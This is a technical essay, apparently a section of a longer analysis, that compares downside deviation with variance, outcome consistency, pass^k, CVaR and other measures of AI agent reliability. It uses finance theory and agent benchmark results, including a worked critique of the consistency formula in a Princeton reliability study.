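An agent's Sortino ratio is its mean success rate minus the floor, divided by DD. With a floor of 0.90, the numerator is −0.10 for all four agents.

| Agent | DD, floor 0.90 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.100 | −1.00 |
| B | 0.134 | −0.75 |
| A | 0.141 | −0.71 |
| D | 0.402 | −0.25 |

The ratio ranks the agents in exactly the opposite order to DD, so D, which never completes two of its tasks, ranks first. An agent can also improve its ratio by getting worse. If C's success rate on one task drops from 0.80 to 0, its mean falls to 0.72 and its DD triples to 0.30, but its ratio rises from −1.0 to −0.6.

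Funds have the same problem when they earn less than their target. For agents with a strict floor, this is likely to be the normal case, because a success rate cannot exceed 1 and the mean can be at most 0.10 above a floor of 0.90. All 18 configurations that Gao and colleagues tested had mean scores below 0.90, so all would have negative ratios.

Lowering the floor creates other difficulties. At 0.80, the numerator is zero for all four agents, so A, B and D get a ratio of 0, while C's is undefined because its denominator is also zero. At 0.70, A gets 1.6 and D gets 0.32, but B and C, the only two that meet the requirement on every task, have no ratio because they have no shortfall.

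Finance's remedies for negative ratios do not work well here. CFA Institute's *Refining the Sharpe Ratio* (2010) describes a correction that multiplies a negative numerator by the deviation instead of dividing by it. At a floor of 0.90, this ranks the four agents correctly, from −0.010 for C to −0.040 for D. But the corrected score is undefined when the mean equals the floor, and scores for means above the floor are on a different scale from scores for means below it. Balder and Schweizer (2017), in *Risk aversion vs. the Omega ratio*, study a related measure that divides the average gain above a threshold by the average shortfall below it. They advise investors to discard ratios below one, which occur whenever the mean is below the threshold. A user with a strict floor who followed that advice would often have no agents left to compare.

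William Sharpe argues that a higher Sharpe ratio is better even when both ratios are negative. In a message published by the Spaulding Group, a firm that advises on measuring investment performance, he explains that investors can mix any fund with treasury bills until the mixtures carry equal risk. The mixture containing the fund with the higher ratio then has the higher average return. This reasoning applies to the Sortino ratio only if a safe investment earns exactly the target. *Sortino(γ)* (Kroll, Marchioni and Ben-Horin, 2024) proves that if the target differs from the risk-free rate, changing the mix changes the ratio.

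The equivalent for an agent would be a fallback system that succeeds on exactly 90% of runs of every task. A user could give D a random quarter of each task's runs and the fallback the rest. DD would then be about 0.10, the same as C's, and the mean would be 0.875 against C's 0.80. Sharpe's argument is valid for agents too, but a user with such a fallback would have little reason to divide the work at random. If D kept the eight tasks it always completes and the fallback took the other two, the mean would be 0.98. Without a fallback, the user needs both the mean, which is 0.80 for both agents, and DD, which is 0.10 for C and 0.40 for D.

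## Does it tell a user more than symmetric variance?

A user could report the standard deviation of the task success rates alongside the mean instead of DD. Standard deviation is more familiar and needs no floor, but it does not distinguish agent A from agent B. Both have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.10, although most of A's variance comes from the one task it does badly and most of B's comes from the two tasks it always completes.

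DD separates them at three of these four floors:

| Floor | DD of A | DD of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.063 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| 0.90 | 0.141 | 0.134 |
| 1.00 | 0.224 | 0.224 |

The gap closes because a higher floor brings more tasks below it. Once no task exceeds the floor, DD leaves nothing out, and

DD² = variance between tasks + (floor − mean)²

If a user requires 100% success on every task, two agents with the same mean and variance must have the same downside deviation (DD), so DD adds no information beyond the mean and variance. It adds information only if an agent's success rate on some tasks exceeds the required rate.

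Whether B deserves its better score is also debatable. With a floor of 0.80, A falls short on one task and B on eight, and the average shortfall across all tasks is 0.03 for A and 0.04 for B. B scores better because squaring makes A's one shortfall of 0.30 count 36 times as much as each of B's shortfalls of 0.05.

### When an improvement counts as risk

Unlike downside deviation (DD), variance can rise when an agent improves. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of runs of every task, and its developer then raises half the tasks to 100%. The standard deviation across tasks rises from 0 to 0.05. If the required success rate is 95%, DD falls from 0.05 to 0.035. If it is 90%, DD is zero both before and after.

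The new version stochastically dominates the old one in the first degree, meaning that it has no more tasks than the old one below any given success rate. Anyone who prefers success to failure would choose it, wherever they set their floor. Second-degree dominance is a weaker condition, which requires only that the average shortfall be no larger at any floor. Agent C, with 0.80 on every task, dominates B in this sense. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A has the larger average shortfall at a floor of 0.70 and the smaller one at 0.80, so users can reasonably disagree about which is better.

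Porter's 1974 theorem, that semivariance below a fixed target never favours a dominated investment, carries over to DD. DD² at τ is twice the area under the curve of an agent's average shortfall plotted against the floor, from 0 to τ. If one agent's curve is nowhere above another's, its area cannot be larger, and so neither can its DD.

Distances from the mean don't have this property, because raising some success rates also raises the mean. In the example, the tasks that stayed at 0.90 were at the mean before and are now 0.05 below it, so they now add to the variance.

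How much harm this does depends on how the user combines the mean with the spread. A user who subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean would reject the improved agent only if the multiple were greater than 1. If the user prefers an agent only when its mean is higher and its variance is lower, they could not choose between the two versions. DD avoids the problem for any fixed floor. It may still give both versions the same score, as it does at 0.90, and then the user needs the mean to decide.

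### Two variances that pull in opposite directions

So far, variance has meant variance between tasks, but people who test agents often mean variance between runs of the same task. For pass-or-fail scores, the mean fixes the sum of the two, so at a given mean, lowering one raises the other. Asking for an agent with "low variance" is therefore ambiguous. For its mean, C has the lowest possible variance between tasks and the highest possible variance between runs, and D is the reverse.

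Some testers report different kinds of variation separately. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark of physics engineering, describes three runs of Claude Sonnet 5.5 on each of 26 tasks. It gives one figure for the variation within tasks, another for the differences between tasks and a third for the change in the overall score from run to run.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of total variance that lies between tasks. The ICC is 0 for agent C and 1 for agent D, which never completes two of its ten tasks. The paper acknowledges that the ICC reflects task difficulty as well as the agent's consistency. For example, adding ten impossible tasks to agent C's ten raises its ICC from 0 to 0.67, even though the agent is the same.

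The name can also refer to a different split. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses an ICC to compare agent configurations on a single task, so "between" means between configurations. A high value means that one run is good evidence of which configuration is better. The paper warns that even a high value can mislead, because some runs finish without a genuine attempt at the task.

### The Princeton study

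Rabanser, Kapoor and their colleagues at Princeton based their consistency score on the variation between runs. Their study, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it.

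Rabanser and colleagues calculated twelve scores in four groups. Consistency covers whether runs agree in outcome, sequence of actions and cost. Robustness measures how well the agent copes with faulty tools, reformatted data and reworded instructions. Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with its results, and safety covers broken rules and the harm they cause. The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. They kept safety separate because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

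Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy (the mean success rate) rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could complete a task often did not complete it on every attempt. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, and the researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task.

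### How the consistency formula went wrong

The study's outcome consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The agent's score is the average over tasks. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. Four successes in five runs give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

The preprint used a different formula, which Princeton's *Methodology* page sets out:

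consistency = 1 − sample variance of the runs / p(1 − p)

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, and any negative result becomes 0. The sample variance divides by K − 1 instead of K, where K is the number of runs. For pass-or-fail runs it equals p(1 − p) × K / (K − 1), so with five runs the fraction is 1.25 for every task with mixed results. The formula then gives −0.25, so all of these tasks scored 0, whether the agent succeeded four times in five or three. An agent's consistency was therefore the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

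Four readers independently reported the mistake. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the study's results, the researchers attribute it to dividing by K − 1. But if they had only changed this to K, every mixed task would still score 0, because the fraction would be exactly 1. The new formula works because it also replaces p(1 − p) in the denominator with its maximum value, 0.25.

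A small bias remains. If an agent succeeds on a task half the time, the correct score is 0, but chance alone makes the average score over five runs 0.2.

### What outcome consistency rewards

The new formula can be rewritten as

(2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p)

Since p(1 − p) is the variance between runs of one task, an agent's outcome consistency is 1 minus four times the average variance between runs. The two parts of the variance add up to mean × (1 − mean), so the same score can also be written in terms of the variance between tasks:

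outcome consistency = (2 × mean − 1)² + 4 × variance between tasks

At a fixed mean, outcome consistency therefore rises as an agent's success rates become more uneven. For the four agents with a mean of 0.80, the first term is always 0.36:

| Agent | Variance between tasks | Average variance between runs | Outcome consistency | DD, floor 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.045 |
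| A | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.095 |
| D | 0.16 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.358 |

D has perfect consistency but the worst DD. The two measures also conflict for GPT-6 Astra on the desktop tasks. Its outcome consistency is 0.97, compared with 0.55 for the imaginary agent with the same mean, but Astra's DD is much worse.

The first term is also smallest at a mean of 0.5, so an agent that rarely succeeds gets credit for failing consistently. If an agent's success rate on every task rises from 0.10 to 0.50, its outcome consistency drops from 0.64 to 0. Variance between runs, like variance between tasks, can therefore penalise an improvement. With a floor of 0.80, DD improves over the same change, falling from 0.70 to 0.30.

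In the tracker's table, as it stood in November 2026, the least accurate of the 15 agents succeeds on 16.7% of runs but has the fifth-highest score for outcome consistency, 0.80. Another agent succeeds on 50.3% of runs and has the lowest score, 0.55. The agents are built on the study's 15 models, which were released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). They include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but nothing as recent as GPT-6 Astra.

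An agent with a mean of 16.7% cannot score below 0.44 on outcome consistency, however its successes are distributed, whereas one with a mean of 50.3% can score almost 0. Outcome consistency divides the variance by a constant 0.25, so it is not adjusted for the agent's accuracy, although an appendix to the study describes it that way. The ICC is adjusted, because it divides by mean × (1 − mean). The two agents score 0.80 and 0.55 on outcome consistency, but about 0.64 and 0.55 on the ICC.

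With a floor of 0.80, DD cannot produce the same error. Whatever the agents' results on individual tasks, DD is at least 0.63 for the agent with a 16.7% success rate and at most 0.56 for the one with a 50.3% success rate.

The published averages don't include success rates for each task, so we can calculate DD exactly only for a floor of 1.00, where it depends on just the mean and variance. The next table shows six of the 15 agents. The last two columns assume that the tracker averages accuracy and consistency over tasks in the same way.

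| Mean success rate (%) | Outcome consistency | Variance between tasks | DD, floor 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 79.1 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 79.0 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| 52.8 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 50.3 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| 16.7 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.88 |

The agent that fails five times out of six has the lowest variance between tasks of the 15 agents. A user who looked for low variance of either kind would rate it highly, but it ranks last on downside deviation.

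DD at this floor ranks the 15 agents in almost the same order as the mean success rate, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The only clear change of order is between the agents with 52.8% and 50.3%. The less accurate agent has the lower DD because its failures are more evenly spread. On these figures, DD is a much better guide than variance, but it adds little to the mean. A lower floor could separate the agents more, since it would ignore differences among the tasks they do well.

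### In defence of consistency

Rabanser and colleagues want measures of reliability that are independent of capability, because accuracy is scored separately. They therefore did not intend outcome consistency to show which agent is better. Their overall reliability score, in which outcome consistency counts for only a ninth, also puts the agent with 16.7% last.

They also argue that consistent failure has practical value. They call an agent that succeeds on a fixed 60% of tasks "far more manageable" than one that succeeds 60% of the time on every task, because its developer knows what to repair. DD does not reward this consistency, which may matter more than a lower DD to a user who can route the failing tasks elsewhere.

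In their airline example, an agent approves the same refund request on three attempts out of five and refuses it on two. Customers in identical circumstances then get different answers, which could damage the airline's reputation and expose it to legal claims. If the refund is due, an agent that always refuses it has a larger shortfall but treats customers alike. For an organisation that has to show equal treatment, variation between runs is itself a harm, and a score based only on shortfalls will understate it.

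The argument about routing depends on knowing which tasks will fail. Repeated tests can identify them if the same tasks keep coming back. For new tasks, the user needs another warning sign, and the agents' own confidence is a weak one. The study measures how often an agent reports more confidence in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5, and the 15 agents range from 0.54 to 0.75. The researchers asked for this confidence only after the agent had finished, when it is too late to send the task elsewhere. A user may therefore be unable to predict how even a perfectly consistent agent will do on a new kind of task.

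### Do downside measures change rankings?

Finance researchers have long disputed whether downside measures make a difference in practice. *Does the Choice of Performance Measure Influence the Evaluation of Hedge Funds* (Eling and Schuhmacher, 2007) compared the Sharpe ratio with 12 other measures on 2,763 hedge funds. The funds' returns were far from a normal distribution's symmetrical bell curve, yet the measures ranked the funds almost identically. *Does the Measure Matter in the Mutual Fund Industry?* (Eling, 2008) found the same for 38,954 funds in seven asset classes and concluded that the Sharpe ratio is generally adequate.

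Zakamulin (2010), in *The Choice of Performance Measure Does Influence the Evaluation of Hedge Funds*, tried to explain these high correlations and rejected the conclusion that the choice of measure doesn't matter. Adcock, Areal and colleagues (2010), in *Does the use of downside risk-adjusted measures impact the performance*, summarise the explanation as being that rankings differ only if the funds' returns are distributed in different shapes. If every fund's returns are lopsided in the same way, the Sharpe ratio is wrong by a similar amount for all of them, so switching to a downside measure hardly changes their order.

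Adcock and colleagues' results fit this account. For British investment trusts, the Sharpe ratio and the downside measures agreed more closely than they had expected from the shape of the returns. When they simulated returns whose asymmetry varied more, agreement fell considerably. They also cite a 2003 comparison of shares in which the rank correlation reached 80% for symmetrical returns but was below 5% in some cases for asymmetrical ones.

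Even when two measures produce strongly correlated rankings, individual funds can change position enough to matter to an investor choosing a single fund. *Assessing Hedge Fund Performance* ranks 149 hedge funds by ten measures and reports strong correlations between the rankings, but also many significant changes in individual funds' positions.

Individual stocks give more varied results than funds. *Comparing and Selecting Performance Measures Using Rank Correlations* (Caporin and Lisi, 2011) tested up to 80 versions of performance measures on 1,236 American stocks. The Sortino and Omega ratios ranked the stocks almost identically, with a correlation above 0.98. Omega's correlation with the Sharpe ratio was 0.99 over ten years, but only 0.72 over the last three, which ended in the financial crisis of October 2008.

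In Caporin and Lisi's study of stocks, the threshold affected rankings more than the formula did. They calculated ratios of gains above a threshold to shortfalls below it, with various exponents. Over ten years, ratios with the same threshold usually ranked the stocks similarly, with average correlations of 0.87 or more. The average correlation was only 0.15 between ratios with a threshold of −2% a month and ratios with one of +2%. These averages exclude the exponents for the most aggressive investors, which produced erratic rankings. If agents behave like these stocks, two users who require different success rates could need quite different agents, and no measure that ignores the required rate could serve them both.

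### The location-scale condition

There is a condition under which the rankings have to agree. Suppose every fund's return can be written as

return = mean + standard deviation × Z

where Z is a random quantity with the same distribution for all the funds. Each fund's distribution is then the same basic shape, moved along the scale and stretched. This is the location-scale condition. The shape can be lopsided, as long as all the funds share it.

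If the target equals the risk-free rate, the Sharpe ratio is the number of standard deviations by which a fund's mean return exceeds the target. When the shape of the return distribution is fixed, that number also determines how often the fund falls short and by how many standard deviations. The Sortino ratio therefore rises and falls with the Sharpe ratio. Schuhmacher and Eling (2012), in *A decision-theoretic foundation for reward-to-risk performance measures*, prove this for a large class of measures, including those based on partial moments, under two further mild conditions.

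Many distributions that analysts use in finance meet the condition. Schuhmacher, in *Sufficient Conditions for Expected Utility to Imply Drawdown-Based Performance Rankings*, mentions the normal and extreme value distributions among others. *On the Role of Skewness, Kurtosis, and the Location and Scale Condition* adds that strongly lopsided returns, even if they differ from fund to fund, are not enough reason to reject the Sharpe ratio.

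The condition also weakens the dominance-based case against variance. Schuhmacher and Auer (2014) show in *Sufficient conditions under which SSD- and MR-efficient sets are identical* that, when a general version of the condition holds and a riskless investment is available, choosing by mean and risk gives the same set of investments as choosing by second-degree stochastic dominance.

Agents don't always meet the condition, because success rates are limited to between 0 and 1. As an agent improves, more of its tasks reach a success rate of 1, and the remaining weak tasks form a tail on the left. A poor agent has the opposite shape, with most tasks at or near 0 and a tail on the right. A and B have the same mean and standard deviation but different DDs, so their distributions must differ in shape, which breaks the condition.

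The condition also fails for real agents in the tracker's data. The agent with a mean of 16.7% has a standard deviation across tasks of about 0.30, so a task it always fails lies only 0.56 standard deviations below its mean. The agent with a mean of 80.0% has a standard deviation of 0.35, so a task it always completes lies only 0.57 standard deviations above its mean. If the two distributions had the same shape, no task of either agent could be more than 0.57 standard deviations from its mean, which is impossible because some task must be at least one standard deviation away. Allowing for chance error in the five runs raises both figures to about 0.60, still well below one.

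When the condition fails, rankings can differ but don't have to. These two agents are so far apart that any sensible measure would rank them the same way. Agents with similar means are more likely to change places, but the distributions of their success rates may also be more similar in shape.

### A test on agents

Data on individual tasks could settle whether using downside deviation changes which agent a user would choose. Princeton's runs of 15 agents on the same 191 tasks would be a reasonable start, although five runs per task is few.

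A tester would first choose several floors that real users might set, then randomly split each agent's runs in half. They would use the first half to rank the agents by mean success rate, by standard deviation and by DD at each floor, and the second half to check which differences were due to chance. Resampling both the tasks and the runs within them, as *PhysDesignBench* does for its scores, would show how uncertain each ranking is.

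The comparison should focus on pairs of agents with similar means, because users would find these hard to tell apart. A high correlation across all 15 agents would mostly reflect the gap between the best and worst. DD would be worth reporting if it reversed the order of some close pairs at a realistic floor and those reversals held in the second half of the runs. If it almost never did, a user choosing between agents could rely on the mean, and DD would mainly be useful for finding weak tasks.

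One could also use the same data to check the location-scale condition directly. *Empirically testing for the location–scale condition*, by Vassalos, Dillon and Childs, reviews how economists have tested it. For agents, one would subtract each agent's mean from its task success rates, divide by its standard deviation and compare the resulting distributions. With five runs per task, an estimated success rate can take only six values, so it would take many more runs to distinguish a real difference in shape from the coarseness of the estimates.

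## How does it compare with other measures of bad performance?

Besides variance, people who test agents already use several other measures of bad performance, and some of these rank agents in the opposite order to downside deviation (DD). The table shows DD and four of these measures for the agents with a mean success rate of 0.80. Agent A is weak on one task, B is slightly weak on eight, C succeeds 80% of the time on every task, and D always completes eight tasks and never completes the other two.

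| Measure | Question it answers | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass^5 | How likely are five runs of one task to all succeed? | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Share of tasks at or above 0.80 | How much of the work meets the floor? | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | How often does the agent succeed on its worst task? | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 20% of tasks | How often does it succeed on its worst tasks, on average? | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 |
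| DD, floor 0.80 | How far do tasks fall below the floor, if large shortfalls count more? | 0.095 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.358 |

Lower is better for DD, and higher is better for the rest. The minimum and conditional value at risk (CVaR) rank the four agents in the same order as DD. The share of tasks above the floor puts B last because eight of its tasks fall slightly below the floor. DD disagrees most with pass^5, which ranks D first and C last, while DD ranks C first and D last.

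### Several successes in a row

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent has to get the same request right every time. Programmers were already using pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. That suits code, because automated tests can pick out the attempt that works. For pass^k, all k runs have to succeed. If the runs are independent, the probability is p^k for one task, and the agent's score is the average over tasks:

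pass^k = sum over all tasks of weight × p^k

With k = 5, agent A's weak task adds 0.1 × 0.50⁵ = 0.003 and its nine better tasks add 0.9 × (5/6)⁵ = 0.362, for a total of about 0.36.

Testers have to estimate p^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs and k is 3, four of the ten possible sets of three runs contain no failure, so the estimate is 0.40. Cubing the observed success rate of 0.8 gives 0.51, but Milletarì and Kundu show that this method overestimates p^k on average. Both methods assume that runs are independent, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cautions that real runs often are not.

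Benchmarks now often report pass^k alongside pass@k. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, runs each task three times, and its pass^3 scores are a half to a third of its pass@3 scores. Bjarnason and colleagues describe pass^k as a pessimistic bound on what an agent can do.

An agent with a low pass^k may still be consistent on some tasks. In Yao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of runs in an online shop but had a pass^8 of only about 25%. If it had succeeded 61% of the time on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. Much of its success must have come from tasks it completed almost every time.

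Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a more recent and more extreme case. In Sediqin and colleagues' test of 87 professional tasks, it passed 19.3% of single runs and 13.8% of five-run sequences (pass^5). If its success rate had been 19.3% on every task, its pass^5 would have been 0.03%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that variation in success rates can only raise pass^k above mean^k, and suggests using the gap as a warning not to treat all runs as interchangeable.

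### Why pass^k and downside deviation disagree

Suppose an agent has a success rate of 0.80 on each of two tasks. Its pass^5, the chance of five successes in a row averaged over the tasks, is 0.8⁵ = 0.33. If its success rate rises to 1.00 on one task and falls to 0.60 on the other, the mean success rate stays at 0.80, but pass^5 improves to 0.54, the average of 1.00 and 0.08. With a floor of 0.80, the same change worsens DD, which rises from 0 to 0.14.

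This happens because p⁵ is convex, so its curve gets steeper as p increases. A 20-point gain in success rate adds 0.67 to the chance of five successes on the task that improves, while a 20-point loss removes only 0.25 on the task that gets worse. At a fixed mean, pass^k therefore rises when failures concentrate in a few tasks. DD penalises this concentration because it squares each shortfall.

D beats C on pass^k at every k above 1, not only at k = 5, even though C dominates D in the second degree. At k = 2, pass^k equals the squared mean plus the variance between tasks, so it gives agents with the same mean the same ranking as outcome consistency. But pass^k has the advantage over variance and outcome consistency that it never falls when an agent improves on a task.

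Pass^5 and DD also rank GPT-6 Astra and the imaginary agent with the same mean in opposite orders on the desktop tasks. Astra completed 42 of the 50 tasks every time, so its estimated pass^5 is 0.84, compared with 0.50 for the imaginary agent. The imaginary agent scores much better on DD.

Which ranking is more useful depends on how the work repeats. Suppose ten customers each have a different one of the ten tasks and repeat it five times a week. With D, eight customers have a perfect week and two get nothing done. With C, only about three have a perfect week on average, but nearly all get something done. Both are expected to fail ten of the 50 runs. The pass^5 score measures how many customers see no failures, and DD gives most weight to the customers with the most failures.

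Suppose a customer needs all ten tasks done once, and a single failure ruins the job. The chance of success is 0.107 with C, 0.100 with B, 0.097 with A and zero with D. DD ranks the agents in the same order. If the customer needs five tasks drawn independently at random from the mix, the chance is 0.8⁵ = 0.33 with any of the four. A high pass^k is therefore a good sign for someone who repeats one task, but it can mislead someone whose project combines different tasks.

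Allowing retries also reverses the ranking. The pass@5 scores are 0.9997 for C, 0.999 for B, 0.997 for A and 0.80 for D, again in the same order as DD, because retrying fails only on tasks the agent never completes. Milletarì and Kundu found that pass^k and pass@k can change differently during training. For Qwen-3.8-27b, pass^k improved along with the mean success rate, but pass@5 showed no clear change and pass@20 barely changed. They conclude that training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already do.

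A developer trying to raise pass^k would also focus on tasks that nearly work, while one trying to lower DD would focus on the worst tasks. Raising the success rate on one of D's failing tasks from 0 to 0.50 adds only 0.003 to pass^5, but cuts DD from 0.36 to 0.27 at a floor of 0.80. Raising one of C's tasks from 0.80 to 1.00 adds 0.067 to pass^5 and leaves DD at zero.

Adjusting pass^k for the mean does not resolve the conflict. *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the mean success rate. D scores a perfect 1.00 and C scores 0.64. An agent that always completes the same tenth of its tasks and never completes the others would also score 1.00.

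### Worst tasks, worst runs and worst prompts

CVaR and the minimum are closer to DD in purpose, but anyone reporting them needs to specify what the worst cases are drawn from, such as tasks or runs. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) uses CVaR for the average over the hardest 10% of tasks. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) uses CVaR for the average over the worst runs of a language-model workflow.

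When runs are marked pass or fail and pooled across tasks, the tester can't use the average of the worst 20% of runs or the minimum to compare agents A to D. A fifth of each agent's runs fail, so both measures are zero for all four. As with DD, the tester has to calculate a success rate for each task first, or score runs on a scale.

Zhang and colleagues had eight models collect and clean trade records in five tasks, with ten versions of each, and graded the output against the correct records. A perfect set scored 1, and missing or invented records lowered the score. For each model's 50 runs, they calculated the minimum score, the average score of the worst 20% of runs (CVaR) and the share of runs that scored at least 0.9.

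| Model | Mean | Minimum | CVaR, worst 20% of runs | Share of runs at 0.9 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.930 | 0 | 0.720 | 0.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.924 | 0.787 | 0.799 | 0.60 |

The two models' means are almost equal, but the other measures give conflicting rankings. GPT-5 reached 0.9 more often, while Haiku never missed it by much. If the threshold were 0.5, every Haiku run would pass and at least one GPT-5 run would fail, so Haiku would also have the higher share of passing runs.

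DD over these runs would also favour Haiku. With a floor of 0.9, 40% of Haiku's runs fall short, by at most 0.113 each, so its DD cannot exceed 0.072. GPT-5's worst run alone puts its DD at 0.127 or more. A user who discards any set of records below 0.9 would still be right to choose GPT-5, because a slightly flawed set is as useless to them as an empty one.

The minimum is the simplest of these measures and can point to a specific fault. GPT-4o had a mean of 0.805 and a minimum of zero. Zhang and colleagues ran it another 30 times on a task where its scores were all 0 or 1. It succeeded in the 14 runs where it changed a wrong page number in its request and failed in the other 16. But the minimum depends on a single result, so one broken task can set an agent's score to zero, and adding tasks can lower the score but never raise it.

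Averaging over a larger tail makes the score less fragile. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) tested 11 models on 901 prompts about socially sensitive subjects. Three language models, including two of the 11 being tested, judged each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable facts. The researchers combined the ratings into one risk score and averaged it over the worst 5% of prompts, about 45. They used a logarithmic scale because, on a scale from 0 to 1, ten of the 11 models averaged above 0.96 on their worst 5%, too close together to distinguish easily.

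Abhishek and colleagues argue that average risk hides large differences in the tail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower mean risk than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.45 against 0.46) but a worse tail, with a CVaR of 3.78 against 3.50. However, these are the only two of the 11 models whose order differs between the two measures. The rank correlation between mean and CVaR is 0.99, and every pair of models whose CVaRs differ twofold differs even more in the mean. The study gives stronger evidence that CVaR can be calculated and reported for language models than that it changes which model a user should choose.

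Some neighbouring models were also too close to separate statistically. Abhishek and colleagues therefore recommend sorting models into tiers and excluding any whose CVaR exceeds the user's tolerance. That tolerance adds a requirement to CVaR, much like a floor.

### The gap between good and bad runs

Other researchers measure the gap between an agent's best and worst results. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) define unreliability as the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles of a model's scores on repeated runs of one instruction, averaged over instructions. They call the 90th-percentile score "aptitude", meaning what the model achieves when things go well.

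One study used 600 instructions for jobs such as writing code, querying a database and solving word problems. In one setting, the model received the whole instruction at once. In another, a simulated user revealed it in pieces, at most one per turn. Each of 15 models attempted every instruction ten times in each setting. Average performance was 39% lower when the instruction came in pieces. The models could often still do the work, but much less dependably. Aptitude fell by only 16%, but unreliability more than doubled, with an average gap of about 50 points out of 100 between good and bad runs.

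The gap is informative for graded results, but crude for pass-or-fail tasks. With enough runs, any task with a success rate between 0.1 and 0.9 has a gap of 1, because its 10th percentile is a failure and its 90th is a success. Agents A and C would both score 1, B would score 0.8 and D would score 0, the best possible result. A model that always fails also has a gap of 0, which is why Laban and Hayashi report aptitude as well. The gap also doesn't take a required minimum into account, so a fall from 100 to 50 counts the same as a fall from 50 to 0.

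### Comparing whole distributions

The closest earlier import from portfolio theory avoids choosing a percentile or a worst fraction. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, by researchers at IBM, treats a model's scores as an investor would treat the returns on a portfolio, and ranks models by how nearly they dominate one another. The method has four steps:

1. Score every response on several metrics, convert each score to its percentile among all models' responses, and combine the percentiles into one number with a weighted geometric mean.
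2. For each model, sort these numbers from worst to best and plot their running total. At any fraction of the responses, the height of the curve is that fraction times the CVaR.
3. Compare two models by their curves. A model dominates if its curve is never lower. Otherwise, calculate a violation ratio: the squared gap where its curve is lower, added up and divided by the squared gap over the whole range.
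4. Average each model's ratios against all its rivals. The lowest average ranks first, and resampling the data shows which differences are statistically significant.

For the four agents' success rates, the method gives C a violation ratio of 0 against every other agent and D a ratio of 1. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because B's curve is higher over the worst 40% of tasks and A's is higher after that. A's violation ratio against B is 0.27 and B's against A is 0.73, so the method ranks the agents C, A, B, D. DD instead ranks B ahead of A at every floor above 0.50 and below 1.00.

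The researchers first compared 12 language models on 5,000 instructions, using eight automatic metrics of how well a response matched the expected one. They checked the resulting dominance ranking against ratings by ChatGPT, which stood in for human judges. The two agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.75.

The mean win rate, a common leaderboard score, ranked models differently from the other measures. It counts how often a model beats the others, but not by how much. It put the model Flan-T5 sixth, while the other rankings put it close to last because its worst responses were so poor. The share of tasks above a floor has the same weakness, because it ignores how far the failed tasks fall below the floor.

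In the second comparison, which covered toxic language, five models each completed about 20,000 prompts ten times. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the larger models produced more toxic text. The method uses one distribution of scores per model, so it cannot show whether a toxic response comes from a prompt that always produces one or from chance variation between runs.

Several of the same researchers extended the method within months. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) compares models on several metrics at once without merging them into one number, so the test also reflects how the metrics vary together. Other recent work, by Zhang and colleagues and by Abhishek and colleagues, uses CVaR at a single fraction. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses CVaR in training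 and produces a model that lets the user set the fraction when running it. None of these studies measures squared shortfalls below a fixed floor.

### What the user has to choose

Most of these measures require the user to choose a number, and each leaves something out.

| Measure | What the user chooses | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| pass^k | k, the number of successes in a row | Nearly all differences between tasks that often fail |
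| Share above the floor | The floor | The size of each shortfall |
| Minimum | Nothing | Every task except the worst |
| CVaR | The worst fraction | All better tasks, and whether the worst are good enough |
| Percentile gap | Two percentiles | How high or low the scores are |
| Dominance ranking | Weights for the metrics | The user's requirement |
| DD | The floor and the power | How far tasks exceed the floor |

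The number k is easiest to choose when it matches the length of a real sequence, such as five daily reports that all have to be right. The choice of k can affect the ranking. A and B tie at k = 2, but B leads by 0.28 to 0.21 at k = 8.

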